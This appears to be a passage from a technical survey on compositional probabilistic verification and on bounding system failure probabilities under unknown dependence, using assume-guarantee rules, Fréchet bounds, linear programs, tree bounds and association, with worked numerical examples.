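An assumption that is itself a probabilistic automaton can keep the component's randomness. *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems*, by Anvesh Komuravelli and colleagues (2012), uses such assumptions. Its rule relies on strong simulation. One automaton simulates another if it can match each of the other's moves with the same action and a suitable distribution over next states, and can keep doing so from the states it reaches.

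Mertens and colleagues state the rule with two premises. The assumption automaton must simulate the first component, and a specification automaton must simulate the second component joined to the assumption. The specification then also simulates the real system, because replacing the assumption with the first component can only remove behaviour. Safety bounds proved for the specification therefore also hold for the real system.

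For the channel, assuming that each transmission is lost with probability 0.01 gives the exact result, 10⁻⁶. The real channel could have millions of states, as long as each transmission is lost with this probability. The same approach solves the barrier problem, because joining an automaton to the second barrier keeps the automaton's random draws independent of the barrier's.

The rule is complete almost trivially, because the first component can always serve as its own assumption. With that assumption, the rule can prove everything that can be proved from the whole model, but using it requires building the whole model. Komuravelli and colleagues instead start with a coarse assumption and refine it whenever a counterexample turns out to be impossible in the real component. How much work this saves depends on how soon the refinement can stop. Kwiatkowska and colleagues doubt that simulation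 helps much in practice, because it often distinguishes behaviours that make no difference to the property.

Learning such an assumption is also difficult. Inferring probabilistic transition systems is undecidable in one version of the learning problem, according to a result cited by He and colleagues. They address this by dropping the requirement that the probabilities leaving a state add up to 1. A weighted assumption gives each transition a weight between 0 and 1 that is at least as large as its true probability. Each failure path in the real system then has a weight at least as large as its probability, so the total weight of the failure paths is an upper bound on the failure probability.

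Their introductory example has two identical nodes. When the system starts, each node becomes ready with probability 0.8, and a ready node later fails with probability 0.1. The probability that both nodes fail must be at most 0.01, and its true value is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0064. The learner first proposes an assumption for node 1 in which the transitions for becoming ready and failing each have weight 1. The path to both nodes failing then has weight 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, which exceeds the limit. The teacher checks this path in the real system, where its probability is only 0.0064, and returns one of the overweighted transitions as a counterexample.

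If the learner lowers node 1's failure weight from 1 to 0.1, the path has weight 0.008, which is within the limit even though the weight for becoming ready is still 1 instead of 0.8. The learner can therefore stop correcting weights once the bound is within the limit, which gives it many more acceptable assumptions. The method is sound and complete, and the number of questions grows polynomially with the size of the decision diagram that stores the weights.

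The excess weight can build up over a long run. Suppose the channel loses a transmission with probability 0.005 when it is quiet and 0.01 when it is congested. A single-state weighted assumption must give each outcome the larger of its two probabilities, so loss gets a weight of 0.01 and delivery gets 0.995, which add up to 1.005. After a thousand transmissions, the total weight of all possible histories is 1.005¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 147, whereas their probabilities would add up to 1. A bound on a later event could be too high by that factor. Keeping the quiet and congested states separate removes the excess but makes the assumption larger.

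### Trade-off curves between components in sequence

Components that run one after another are easier to separate than components that run side by side, because the first affects the next only through the exit at which it hands over control. Mertens and colleagues describe work on such systems by Kazuki Watanabe and colleagues, who represent the arrangement of components as a string diagram, a drawing of boxes joined by wires. Their method relies on multi-objective reachability, the problem of finding which combinations of exit probabilities a scheduler can achieve.

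The boundary of the combinations of exit probabilities that a scheduler can achieve is a trade-off curve. If a component has two exits and the scheduler can make exit 1 more likely only by making exit 2 less likely, the curve shows that restriction, while listing the maximum probability of each exit separately leaves it out.

An example system has twenty components in a row, and in each one the scheduler chooses freely between two exits. The system fails with probability 10⁻¹² from either exit of the last component, so that is the true failure probability whatever the scheduler chooses. But if the analyst records only that each exit has a maximum probability of 1, they have to add the contributions of both exits at every stage. The bound then doubles twenty times, to slightly above 10⁻⁶. The curve also records that the two probabilities add up to at most 1, which keeps the bound at 10⁻¹².

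Using the curve does not loosen the bound on the probability of eventually failing. The total failure probability is the sum, over the exits, of the probability of reaching each exit times the worst failure probability from there, so its maximum lies on the curve. But a curve can have many corners when a component has many exits, and tools may have to approximate it. The bound then stays valid only if the approximation errs on the side of including too many combinations.

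A curve does not solve every problem between parallel components. The previous section's line relating the device's assumption to its guarantee covers every possible value of pA, but each point on it still comes from a single number about the controller. A similar curve for the two barriers would also leave out the fact that their failures are independent.

### Probabilities known only within limits

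All the examples so far treat the probabilities inside a component as known, but often the analyst has only a range because data are limited or conditions vary. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2025) extends the rules to automata whose probabilities are polynomials in unknown parameters. The parameters have fixed values throughout a run, and components can share them. The asymmetric, circular and interleaving rules all carry over. If each of the two premises holds for its own set of parameter values, the conclusion holds for the values common to both sets.

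When components have parameters, information lost at the interface reduces the set of parameter values for which the rule can prove a guarantee. In one example, the rule proves a guarantee of 0.9 only for values of a parameter p up to 0.1, but in the joined system the guarantee holds for every p up to 1/9, whatever the other parameter's value, and for some larger values of p.

Checking a whole parametric model is much harder than checking an ordinary one. It is as hard as showing that a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no real solution, so smaller models are especially valuable. Mertens and colleagues also prove a new rule for monotonicity. If raising a parameter never lowers a probability in either component, whatever the scheduler, then it never lowers it in the joined system. The rule requires that no transition appears or disappears as the parameter changes. An analyst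 who knows that a failure probability never falls as p rises can check the largest p instead of the whole range.

The 2026 extension covers robust automata, where each transition has a set of possible distributions instead of a formula. A second decision-maker, called nature, picks a distribution from the set each time the transition occurs. The rules still hold if every set is convex, meaning it contains all mixtures of its members, and if nature may base its choice on the whole history. The older proof then applies because nature's choices can be treated as part of the scheduler's. Mertens and colleagues give counterexamples to the asymmetric rule for memoryless nature and for non-convex sets. A third counterexample shows that the rule can fail even when both conditions hold, if a tool joins the components by interval arithmetic.

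**Memoryless nature.** Suppose nature must always make the same choice in the same state. In one example, a component passes through the same uncertain step twice, and the bad outcome occurs only if it goes one way the first time and the other way the second. The probability q of the first direction lies between 0.1 and 0.9. When the component runs alone, q must be the same both times, so the bad outcome has probability q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25. In the joined system, the other component changes state between the two visits, so nature may choose a different q each time. Choosing 0.9 and then 0.1 raises the probability of the bad outcome to 0.81. If the analyst believes q is unknown but fixed, a shared parameter is the better model, because it keeps the same value whatever the other component does.

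**Sets with gaps.** If a set is not convex, nature in the joined system can produce mixtures that are unavailable in the component alone. Mertens and colleagues give an example that does not seem to account for schedulers that sometimes stop early, but the following variant avoids this problem. A machine starts in mode 1, where it can overheat, or mode 2, where it can leak. The probability of mode 1 is either 0.9 or 0.1, with nothing in between. Before the start, a supervisor tosses a fair coin and allows only overheating on heads and only a leak on tails, so each accident has probability at most 0.5.

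Under that assumption, the machine alone has an accident with probability at most 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. In the joined system, nature can see the coin and choose the more dangerous setting each time, which raises the probability to 0.9. If the set contained every value from 0.1 to 0.9, the analysis of the machine alone would include a probability of 0.5 for each mode. Its bound would then be 1, which is valid but uninformative here.

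Tools often join two interval models with interval arithmetic, calculating the lowest and highest probability of each joint state separately. The result stays in interval form but admits combinations that neither component allows. In the paper's example, one component reaches one state with probability at most 0.9, but the intervals for the joined model allow 0.95, so the rule's conclusion is false for that model. The conclusion still holds for the exact product of the two components if nature can use the history, because intervals are convex sets.

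Even exact products of convex sets can fail to be convex, so Mertens and colleagues add the missing mixtures each time they join two components. This does not loosen the bound on a single worst-case probability, because one of the original choices always reaches the worst case. The added mixtures can matter when several probabilities have to meet their limits at once. Mertens and colleagues have only theoretical results so far and leave an implementation to future work, so nobody yet knows how tight the bounds would be on a protocol like Zeroconf.

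## What follows when the dependence between components is unknown

The contracts in the previous sections came with a model of how the components interact, but analysts often don't have one. For example, one laboratory may test a valve and another a sensor, without anyone testing the two together. The analyst then has a marginal probability for each component and no information about the joint distribution, so a certified bound has to hold for every joint distribution with those marginals. This requirement barely loosens the bound for some systems, but for others it removes nearly all the benefit of the design from the bound.

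### Bounds from marginal probabilities alone

George Boole raised the problem in 1854. *George Boole and the Bell inequalities* recounts that he asked for the best possible limits on the probability that at least one of n events occurs, and on the probability that they all occur. Let the events have probabilities p₁, …, pₙ.

The probability of at least one event cannot be smaller than the largest pᵢ, because every outcome in which that event occurs already counts. It cannot exceed the sum of the pᵢ either, by the same argument as for the series system in the first section. Therefore

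max pᵢ ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ).

The probability that all the events occur cannot exceed the smallest pᵢ. For the lower limit, note that they all occur unless at least one is missing, and event i is missing with probability 1 − pᵢ. Subtracting the sum of these from 1 gives

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all) ≤ min pᵢ.

Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra (2026), in *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard*, credit Maurice Fréchet with showing that Boole's limits for "at least one" are best possible. This is easy to see for both pairs of limits if we represent each event as a stretch of a line of length 1. Event i has a stretch of length pᵢ and occurs if a point chosen at random on the line falls inside it. The lengths fix the marginal probabilities, but the stretches can overlap in any way.

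- If every stretch starts at the left end, the longest one covers all the others and the shortest lies inside them all. "At least one" then has probability max pᵢ, and "all" has probability min pᵢ.
- If the stretches lie end to end, going back to the left end when the line runs out, they either avoid each other or cover the whole line. "At least one" then has its largest possible probability.
- If the gaps, where the events do not occur, lie end to end in the same way, they cover as much of the line as they can. "All" then has its smallest possible probability.

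Without further information, every value between the two limits is also possible. Using a biased coin to choose between the arrangements that attain the limits leaves every marginal unchanged, and adjusting the bias moves the result smoothly from one limit to the other.

### Cheap for series systems, expensive for redundancy

For the series system of 1,000 components, these limits are 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁶, and the value under independence is almost at the upper limit. That limit is the sum of the components' failure probabilities, which overestimates the system's failure probability only to the extent that components fail together. Independent rare failures rarely happen together. Each of the 499,500 pairs of components does so with probability 10⁻¹⁸, so the overestimate is about 5 × 10⁻¹³, or one two-millionth of the upper limit.

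The sum of the failure probabilities bounds the probability of at least one failure without assuming independence, but if the failures are independent, the bound gets looser as the sum grows. For many small independent failures with sum s, the true probability is about 1 − e⁻ˢ, so the sum is 5% too high at s = 0.1 and 58% too high at s = 1. For a target of 10⁻⁶, the bound can be seriously loose only if failures tend to coincide.

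For the three barriers, the upper bound is 10⁻³, as before. Ten such barriers have the same bound, although independence would give 10⁻³⁰. The upper bound for a redundant system is the failure probability of its most reliable barrier, so certifying 10⁻⁶ from marginals alone requires one barrier whose own failure probability is at most 10⁻⁶.

Systems that vote fall between these cases. Suppose three units each fail with probability 10⁻³ and the system fails if at least two of them do. The expected number of failed units is 0.003, and every system failure involves at least two, so the system fails with probability at most 0.003/2 = 0.0015. If all three units always fail together, the system fails with probability 0.001. It reaches the bound of 0.0015 if each pair of units fails together with probability 0.0005 and all three never do. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds*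 (Salako, 2025) shows how to construct joint distributions that reach bounds of this kind.

If the units failed independently, the voting system would fail with probability about 3 × 10⁻⁶. If only their individual failure probabilities are known, the best provable upper bound is 0.0015, which is worse than the 0.001 for a single unit.

When the units differ, the analyst can improve the bound by setting aside the least reliable ones. If the system fails when at least k units fail, then every system failure includes at least k − r failures among the units left after setting aside r. The system's failure probability is therefore at most the sum of the remaining units' failure probabilities, divided by k − r. Salako's formula implies that the smallest of these bounds, over all r from 0 to k − 1, is the best possible unless it exceeds 1. If k = 2 and the units have failure probabilities of 10⁻⁵,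 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, halving the whole sum gives 5.15 × 10⁻⁴, but setting aside the worst unit gives 3 × 10⁻⁵.

Multiplying the marginals when failures are dependent produces an error whose direction depends on the system's design. The covariance of two failures is the probability that both occur minus the product of their separate probabilities. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) points out that the two successes have the same covariance as the two failures. Suppose two components each fail with probability 0.1 and the covariance is 0.05. Both then fail with probability 0.06, compared with 0.01 under independence, and at least one fails with probability 0.14, compared with 0.19. Positive dependence therefore makes multiplication pessimistic for a series system and optimistic for a redundant one.

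### Many unreliable steps in a row

The series bound guarantees a high probability of success only while the failure probabilities add up to much less than 1. For a task that succeeds only if all n steps succeed, the guaranteed probability is p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1), which falls to zero once the average reliability is 1 − 1/n or lower. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the example of four components that each succeed with probability 0.75. Independence would give 0.316, but the certified lower bound is 0, because the marginals are consistent with exactly one step failing on every attempt, each failing a quarter of the time.

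| Steps | Reliability of each step | Success if independent | Guaranteed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.316 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.349 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.606 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.990 | 0.99 |

Few real tasks would fail this way, with each step failing only when all the others succeed. But testing the steps separately cannot rule it out, and combining the same marginals differently would not help. The analyst has to make the steps more reliable or learn something about how their failures depend on one another.

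### Sharp at every gate, loose overall

Engineers often describe a system failure by a fault tree, which combines basic events through "and" and "or" gates. Applying the Fréchet bounds at each gate and passing the resulting interval up the tree always gives a valid result, but it can be far too wide even though each gate's bounds are the best possible for that gate.

Suppose events A and B each have probability 0.5, and the system fails if "A and B" or "A and not B" occurs. The system then fails exactly when A occurs, so its failure probability is 0.5 whatever the dependence between A and B. Calculating the bound gate by gate gives a much wider interval. Each combination has a probability between 0 and 0.5, so the "or" gate gives an interval from 0 to 1, which provides no information. The interval is this wide because the "or" gate calculation uses only the two input intervals and not the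 fact that both came from the same A and B.

The loss can be much larger for rare events. Suppose 1,000 accident sequences each require the same valve to fail, which has probability 10⁻⁶, and a different operating condition to hold, which has probability 0.01. Each sequence then has probability at most 10⁻⁶, and the gate-by-gate calculation adds these bounds to get 10⁻³. But no accident can happen unless the valve fails, so the probability of an accident is at most 10⁻⁶. The system therefore meets a target of 10⁻⁶, although the gate-by-gate bound is a thousand times too large to establish this.

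Rewriting the tree as "the valve fails, and at least one of the conditions holds" removes the problem here, because the valve then appears only once. The gate-by-gate bound becomes 10⁻⁶. When no basic event appears twice, gate-by-gate bounds are sharp for the whole tree. The branches below each gate then share no events, so the worst arrangement inside one branch does not restrict how its outcome overlaps with those of the others.

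Some trees cannot be written without repeating a unit. For example, the two-out-of-three vote is "A and B, or A and C, or B and C", and adding the bounds for the three pairs gives 0.003. Grouping it as "A and (B or C), or B and C" lowers this to 0.002. The sharp bound is 0.0015, and finding it requires considering all three units together.

### Boole's problem as a linear program

In 1965 Theodore Hailperin gave a method that always finds the sharp bounds. It treats the joint distribution as the unknown. With n events there are 2ⁿ combinations of what does and does not occur, and each combination gets one variable for its probability. The variables cannot be negative and must add up to 1. For each event, the variables of the combinations that include it must add up to its marginal probability. Minimising the total probability of the combinations in which the system fails gives the lower bound,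 and maximising it gives the upper bound. The constraints and this total are linear in the variables, so each bound can be found by linear programming.

The fault tree with A and B gives four variables. The marginal constraint for A requires the combinations "A and B" and "A and not B" to have a total probability of 0.5. The system fails in exactly these combinations, so its minimum and maximum failure probabilities are both 0.5.

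Each such program has a companion, called its dual, which produces a short proof of the bound. For an upper bound, the dual looks for a constant and a weight for each event such that the constant plus the weights of the events that occur is at least 1 whenever the system fails, and never negative otherwise. Taking expected values turns this into a bound, namely the constant plus the sum of each weight times its marginal probability. The constant is zero in all the examples so far:

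- The series system gives every component a weight of 1.
- The redundant system gives one barrier, the most reliable, a weight of 1 and the others 0.
- The vote among three equal units gives each unit a weight of ½.
- The valve example gives the valve a weight of 1 and every operating condition 0.

The obstacle is the program's size, since thirty events already need more than a billion variables. This is the same rapid growth that splitting the model was meant to avoid. There is always an optimal solution in which at most n + 1 combinations have positive probability, or 31 for thirty events, but it is hard to find out which ones.

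If all the events have the same marginal probability and only the number of failures matters, the analyst can merge all combinations with the same number of failures into one variable, leaving 1,001 variables for 1,000 components. If the probabilities of pairs of events are also known, *Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions* (2021) gives bounds on the probability that at least one event occurs, which can be computed in polynomial time.

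Sharp bounds are NP-hard to compute for general formulas, even from marginals alone, so no method is likely to be fast for every fault tree. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. The proof starts with any logical formula and gives each of its variables probability ½. If some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, that assignment can have probability ½ and the assignment with every value flipped can have the other ½. Each variable is then true with probability ½, as required, and the formula holds with probability at least ½. If no assignment satisfies the formula, its probability is 0. The sharp upper bound is therefore above 0 exactly when the formula can be satisfied, and deciding whether a formula can be satisfied is the standard example of an NP-hard problem.

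In 1988 Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou studied the related problem of probabilistic satisfiability, which is to decide whether any joint distribution gives each of several clauses its stated probability. This problem is also NP-hard, and Kaski and colleagues note that it remains so when each clause contains at most two variables and no negation. They also prove that the bound on the probability that at least one event occurs, which is just a sum when only marginals are given, becomes NP-hard to compute once the input includes probabilities of pairs.

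### From events to quantities

Many guarantees concern amounts, such as a delay, a load or a cost, and the analyst wants to know how likely the total is to exceed some limit. If the analyst does not know a component's exact distribution, they can use a probability box instead. For every threshold, the box gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the quantity is at or below that threshold.

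Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, bounds the distribution of the infection probability in a herd of imported animals using only a minimum of 0.0002, a median of 0.0016 and a maximum of 0.0032. The chance that the infection probability is at most 0.001 can then be anything from 0 to 0.5. Further data would bring these limits closer together, and they would meet if the distribution were fully specified.

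The Fréchet bounds limit the probability that one quantity is at most x and another is at most y. *The Fréchet Contingency Array Problem is Max-Plus Linear* (Truffet, 2018) restates Fréchet's result that a single joint distribution reaches the upper bound for every pair of thresholds, and another reaches the lower bound for every pair. The two quantities rise together in the first distribution and move in opposite directions in the second.

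Sums behave differently. Suppose two steps take times X and Y, and their total must stay below a deadline d. Split the deadline into x and d − x. If X is below x and Y is below d − x, the total is below d. The probability of reaching or passing the deadline is therefore at most

P(X ≥ x) + P(Y ≥ d − x),

and the analyst can choose the split that makes this smallest. For two quantities, Makarov (1981) and Rüschendorf (1982) found the sharp bounds, which for continuous distributions agree with the best split. In 1990 Robert Williamson and Tom Downs published algorithms that apply such bounds to probability boxes, and Scott Ferson and colleagues later developed the approach for risk assessment.

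For example, if each of two steps takes longer than t seconds with probability 10⁻ᵗ, splitting a 12-second deadline evenly gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁶, while independence would give about 2.9 × 10⁻¹¹. The bound is roughly 70,000 times higher because a long total usually requires both steps to be slow, just as a redundant system fails only if all its barriers do. The loss is milder in seconds, since with probability 1 − 10⁻⁶ the total stays within about 7.2 seconds if the steps are independent and within 12.6 seconds under any dependence.

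The worst arrangement takes the slowest two in a million runs of each step and pairs them in reverse order, so that the slowest run of one step is paired with the least slow of the other. Every pair takes at least 12 seconds in total. If the two steps always took equally long, the deadline would be only 12 seconds, and the worst arrangement misses that deadline twice as often as equal times do.

This arrangement is the worst for one deadline only. *Sums of two dependent uniform random variables* (2026) stresses that the classical bounds control one tail probability at a time and do not determine which distributions of the total can occur. Suppose two quantities are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. For any z from 1 to 2, their total can be at least z with probability 2 − z. If a single joint distribution achieved this for every z, the total would never be below 1 and would average 1.5,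 but its average is always 1. This does not affect a certificate for one deadline, but a bound on an expected cost that depends on many thresholds can become too high if the analyst takes the worst case separately at each.

### Three or more quantities

The problem is much harder with three or more quantities. Liu, Liu and Teng (2025) report in *Extended Convolution Bounds on the Fréchet Problem* that explicit answers exist only for special kinds of distribution. Splitting the deadline still gives a valid bound, but it is no longer always sharp. For three steps like those above, an even split certifies a deadline of 19.4 seconds at 10⁻⁶.

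The convolution bound, which Blanchet and colleagues published in 2025, does slightly better. The analyst divides the allowed probability of 10⁻⁶ into a small share for each step and a remainder. For each step, they leave out the slowest runs, up to that step's share, and average the times of the next-slowest runs, whose total probability equals the remainder. The sum of the three averages is a valid deadline, and the analyst chooses the division that makes it shortest. Here that division gives each step about 9.5% of the 10⁻⁶, and the deadline is 19.2 seconds. According to Liu and colleagues, the bound is sharp for distributions like these, whose densities steadily fall in the tail, so no deadline shorter than 19.2 seconds can be guaranteed without information about dependence. If the steps were independent, the deadline would be 8.3 seconds.

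Liu and colleagues extend the method to other measures of risk, including the gap between a high and a low quantile of the total. Their bound on this gap is sharp for almost all commonly used continuous distributions.

*Hidden Dependence and Aggregate Tail Risk* (2026) instead narrows the search by showing that the worst case lies within a smaller class of joint distributions. This result holds for risk measures that depend only on the tail, and for totals that never fall when a component's value rises. In the two-step example, only the slowest two in a million runs needed a particular pairing, which suggests why such a reduction is possible. *The upper copula capacity* (2026) still describes the worst-case probability as difficult to compute for functions more general than a sum.

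Where no formula applies, analysts search numerically for the worst case. The rearrangement algorithm, for instance, repeatedly reorders the values of one quantity against the total of the others. A joint distribution found this way shows that the total can be at least that bad, but it does not prove that no other joint distribution is worse. To guarantee a limit, the analyst needs a bound that holds for every possible joint distribution, such as the convolution bound or one from the dual of a linear program.

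Iskandar uses a version of Hailperin's method for quantities, which relies on linear programs. The method cuts each quantity's probability scale into slices, combines the slices into cells, and finds the smallest and largest model output in each cell. The unknowns are the cell probabilities, which must add up to the marginal probability of each slice. In the herd example, an importer chooses how many animals to test, and the method bounds the probability that the loss exceeds 3 million. Four uncertain quantities with twenty slices each give 160,000 cells. If the disease quantities are independent of the test's accuracy, the upper limit on this probability is 0.475. Leaving the dependence between them open raises it to 0.525. The increase is small, but the probability is near one half, where the ratio between any two valid bounds cannot be large.

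Not all of the reported numbers are certified bounds. In one scenario, Iskandar leaves open the dependence between the test's sensitivity and its specificity, which are its accuracy on diseased and on healthy animals. The upper limit there is 0.475, lower than the 0.477 for full independence. That should be impossible, since unknown dependence includes independence. The likely cause is sampling error, because the method averages over random samples for these two quantities. An error of 0.002 hardly matters in the herd example, but it is 2,000 times a target of 10⁻⁶.

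The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of quantities. Twenty quantities with five slices each give 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, cells. Iskandar suggests evaluating a sparse sample of the cells or replacing the model with an approximation that takes less computation, and says that the resulting error still needs study. Until someone bounds that error, these methods can estimate the worst case but cannot certify it.

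## How partial knowledge of dependence narrows the bound

Bounds from marginal probabilities alone allow for every possible dependence between components, including kinds that an engineer could rule out. The engineer may have years of records of how often two barriers failed together, or may know that the same storms threaten every barrier. Such facts can narrow the bound, though not always on the side needed for certification.

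### Pairs in the linear program

An analyst who knows the probability that two components fail together can add it to Hailperin's linear program as one more equation. The equation sets the sum of the variables for all combinations in which both components fail equal to that probability.

Suppose each pair of the three barriers fails together with probability 10⁻⁵. The program has eight unknowns and seven equations (one for the total, three for the marginals and three for the pairs), so only one number remains free. Let t be the probability that all three barriers fail. Then:

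- Any two named barriers fail without the third with probability 10⁻⁵ − t.
- Any one named barrier fails alone with probability 10⁻³ − 2 × 10⁻⁵ + t.

Neither probability can be negative, so t lies between 0 and 10⁻⁵. The upper limit has fallen a hundredfold from 10⁻³, but it is still ten times the target. The system reaches this limit if a single event of probability 10⁻⁵ disables all three barriers and they otherwise fail only one at a time.

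All three barriers fail together at most as often as any two of them do, so one pair with a joint failure probability of at most 10⁻⁶ would be enough to certify the target, regardless of the other pairs. Two independent barriers have a joint failure probability of exactly 10⁻⁶. But even if every pair is independent, all three barriers may still fail together with probability 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the value under full independence, and the same limit holds for ten barriers. To get a tighter bound, the analyst needs information about three or more barriers at once.

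Knowing the pairwise joint failure probabilities narrows the bound more for the voting system, which fails if at least two of its three units fail. Its failure probability is 3 × 10⁻⁵ − 2t, so it lies between 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵. The best upper bound from the marginals alone was 0.0015, fifty times higher.

### Tree bounds for series systems

The probability that at least one of the three barriers fails is 0.003 − 0.00003 + t, which lies between 0.00297 and 0.00298. The marginals alone gave a range of 0.001 to 0.003, so adding the pairwise probabilities raised the lower limit a great deal and hardly changed the upper one.

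Hunter (1976) and Worsley (1982) found an upper bound of this kind for any number of events. Draw each component as a point and join the points with lines until they are all connected, without ever closing a loop. The result is a spanning tree, which has n − 1 lines for n components. If pᵢ is the failure probability of component i and pᵢⱼ the probability that i and j both fail, then

P(at least one fails) ≤ Σ pᵢ − Σ pᵢⱼ,

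where the second sum covers only the lines of the tree. To see why, take any outcome in which k components fail, with k at least 1. The lines that join two failed components form no loop, so there are at most k − 1 of them. The number of failures minus the number of such lines is therefore at least 1, and taking expected values gives the bound. For the three barriers, a tree has two lines and the bound is 0.003 − 0.00002 = 0.00298, which is sharp.

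The best tree is the one with the largest total of joint probabilities. Kruskal's algorithm finds it quickly by repeatedly adding the line with the highest joint probability, skipping any line that would close a loop. *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information* (2017) calls the resulting tree suboptimal, but it is known to be optimal. *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021) uses the algorithm to find the best tree, and also tries a simpler tree that joins each event only to the next in sequence.

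A chain like this works well when failures persist from one moment to the next. Suppose a system passes through 1,000 time steps, each with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, and 90% of the failures at one step are still present at the next. The plain sum is 10⁻⁶. Subtracting the 999 overlaps between consecutive steps, each 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, leaves about 1.01 × 10⁻⁷, roughly a tenth of the sum.

If the failures are pairwise independent, the tree bound subtracts little from the plain sum. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) proves that the tree bound is then the best possible and that the plain sum, capped at 1, is at most 4/3 times as large. The ratio reaches 4/3 for two events of probability ½, where the sum is 1 and the probability that at least one occurs is ¾. For the series system of 1,000 components, pairwise independence lowers the bound by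 only one part in a billion.

With other pair probabilities, the tree bound can be loose. Ramachandra and Natarajan give an example with four events whose marginals add up to 0.87. The best tree lowers the bound to 0.80, but the full linear program lowers it to 0.784. Kaski and colleagues proved that finding the sharp bound is NP-hard, even when the analyst knows that the probabilities are consistent, for example because they were all computed from one set of data. According to *Tree Bounds for Sums of Bernoulli Random Variables* (2019), the problem is easy if the exact joint probabilities are known only for the pairs along a tree.

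The bound is also easy to compute if the analyst has only lower limits on the joint probabilities. Ramachandra and Natarajan cite a result of Boros and colleagues showing that the tree bound computed from those limits is sharp. A series system needs lower limits because overlap between failures reduces the chance that at least one component fails. A redundant system needs upper limits on the same probabilities, which are much harder to establish when the probabilities are small.

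### How little correlation it takes

Engineers often describe dependence by a correlation coefficient. For two events that each have probability p, the correlation φ is their covariance divided by p(1 − p), so

P(both) = p² + φp(1 − p).

The first term is the value under independence. When p is small, the second term overtakes it almost at once, because p² is far smaller than p. For two barriers with p = 10⁻³:

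| Correlation φ | Probability that both fail | Multiple of the independent value | Share of one barrier's failures in which the other also fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 101 | 10.1% |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 100% |

A correlation of 0.01, which researchers in most fields would treat as zero, here makes the joint probability eleven times the product of the marginals. The joint probability of 10⁻⁵ in the example above corresponds to a correlation of only 0.009.

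Testing is unlikely to reveal a correlation this small. In 40,000 joint trials of two barriers with φ = 0.01, the expected number of joint failures is 0.44, so there is about a 64% chance of seeing none. The correlation must also be known more precisely as the components become more reliable, because a correlation of about p is enough to double the joint probability. That is 0.001 for these barriers and 10⁻⁹ for components as reliable as those in the series system.

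Correlations are also hard to compare when the marginals differ. If one barrier fails with probability 10⁻³ and another with probability 10⁻⁵, their correlation cannot exceed about 0.1, which it reaches under complete dependence, when the second fails only if the first does. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that comparisons based on φ can therefore put two systems in the wrong order. A certificate should instead state the joint probability or an upper limit on it.

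### Knowing only the direction of dependence

Sometimes an engineer cannot put a number on the dependence but can argue that good conditions for one component are good for the others. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, gave this idea a precise form, and a journal version followed in 1967 as *Association of Random Variables, with Applications*. Let Xᵢ be 1 if component i works and 0 if it fails. The variables are associated if

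Cov[F(X₁, …, Xₙ), G(X₁, …, Xₙ)] ≥ 0

for every pair of functions F and G that never fall when one of the variables rises.

Taking F = X₁ and G = X₂X₃…Xₙ gives P(all work) ≥ P(component 1 works) × P(the rest work). Repeating this step for the remaining components shows that the probability that all n components work is at least the product of their individual probabilities of working. If the Xᵢ are associated, the failure indicators 1 − Xᵢ are too, so the probability that all the components fail is also at least the product of their failure probabilities.

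Both products are lower bounds, so multiplying is safe for a series system and unsafe for a redundant one, as it was for two components with positive covariance. For the three barriers, the possible ranges are:

| What is known besides the marginals | All three fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 10⁻³ | 0.001 to 0.003 |
| Positive association | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³ | 0.001 to 0.002997 |
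| Negative association | 0 to 10⁻⁹ | 0.002997 to 0.003 |
| Independence | 10⁻⁹ | 0.002997 |

Positive association does not lower the upper limit for the redundant system, since three barriers that always fail together are positively associated. It also barely improves the bound for the series system, because adding the failure probabilities already gave nearly the same bound as multiplying the success probabilities. The gain is larger when components are less reliable. If ten steps each succeed with probability 0.9, the guaranteed probability that all of them succeed is 0 under unknown dependence but 0.349 under positive association.

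Esary and colleagues show that independent variables are associated, and that nondecreasing functions of associated variables are associated too. Suppose each barrier holds if its strength exceeds a shared load. If the strengths and the load are independent, the barriers are associated, because lowering the load or raising a strength never makes a barrier fail. The argument fails if the same condition helps one component and harms another, as when cold weather freezes a valve but keeps a relay from overheating.

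A non-negative covariance proves that two components are associated, but non-negative covariances between every pair do not prove it for three. Suppose two components work independently, each with probability ½, and a third works when exactly one of them does and fails otherwise. Every pair is independent, so every covariance is zero. Yet the three never all work at once, while the product of their probabilities is 1/8. Pairwise data therefore cannot justify using the product as a lower bound for three or more components, and the analyst needs an argument about how the failures arise.

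Esary and colleagues use association to bound more complicated systems. A minimal cut is a smallest set of components whose joint failure brings the system down, such as any two units in the voting system. If the components are associated, the probability that the system works is at least the product, over all minimal cuts, of the probability that the cut has a working member. For three independent units that each fail with probability 10⁻³, the resulting upper bound on the system's failure probability is just below 3 × 10⁻⁶, within 0.1% of the true value. If the units are dependent, the analyst still needs an upper limit on the joint failure probability for each cut, which association does not provide.

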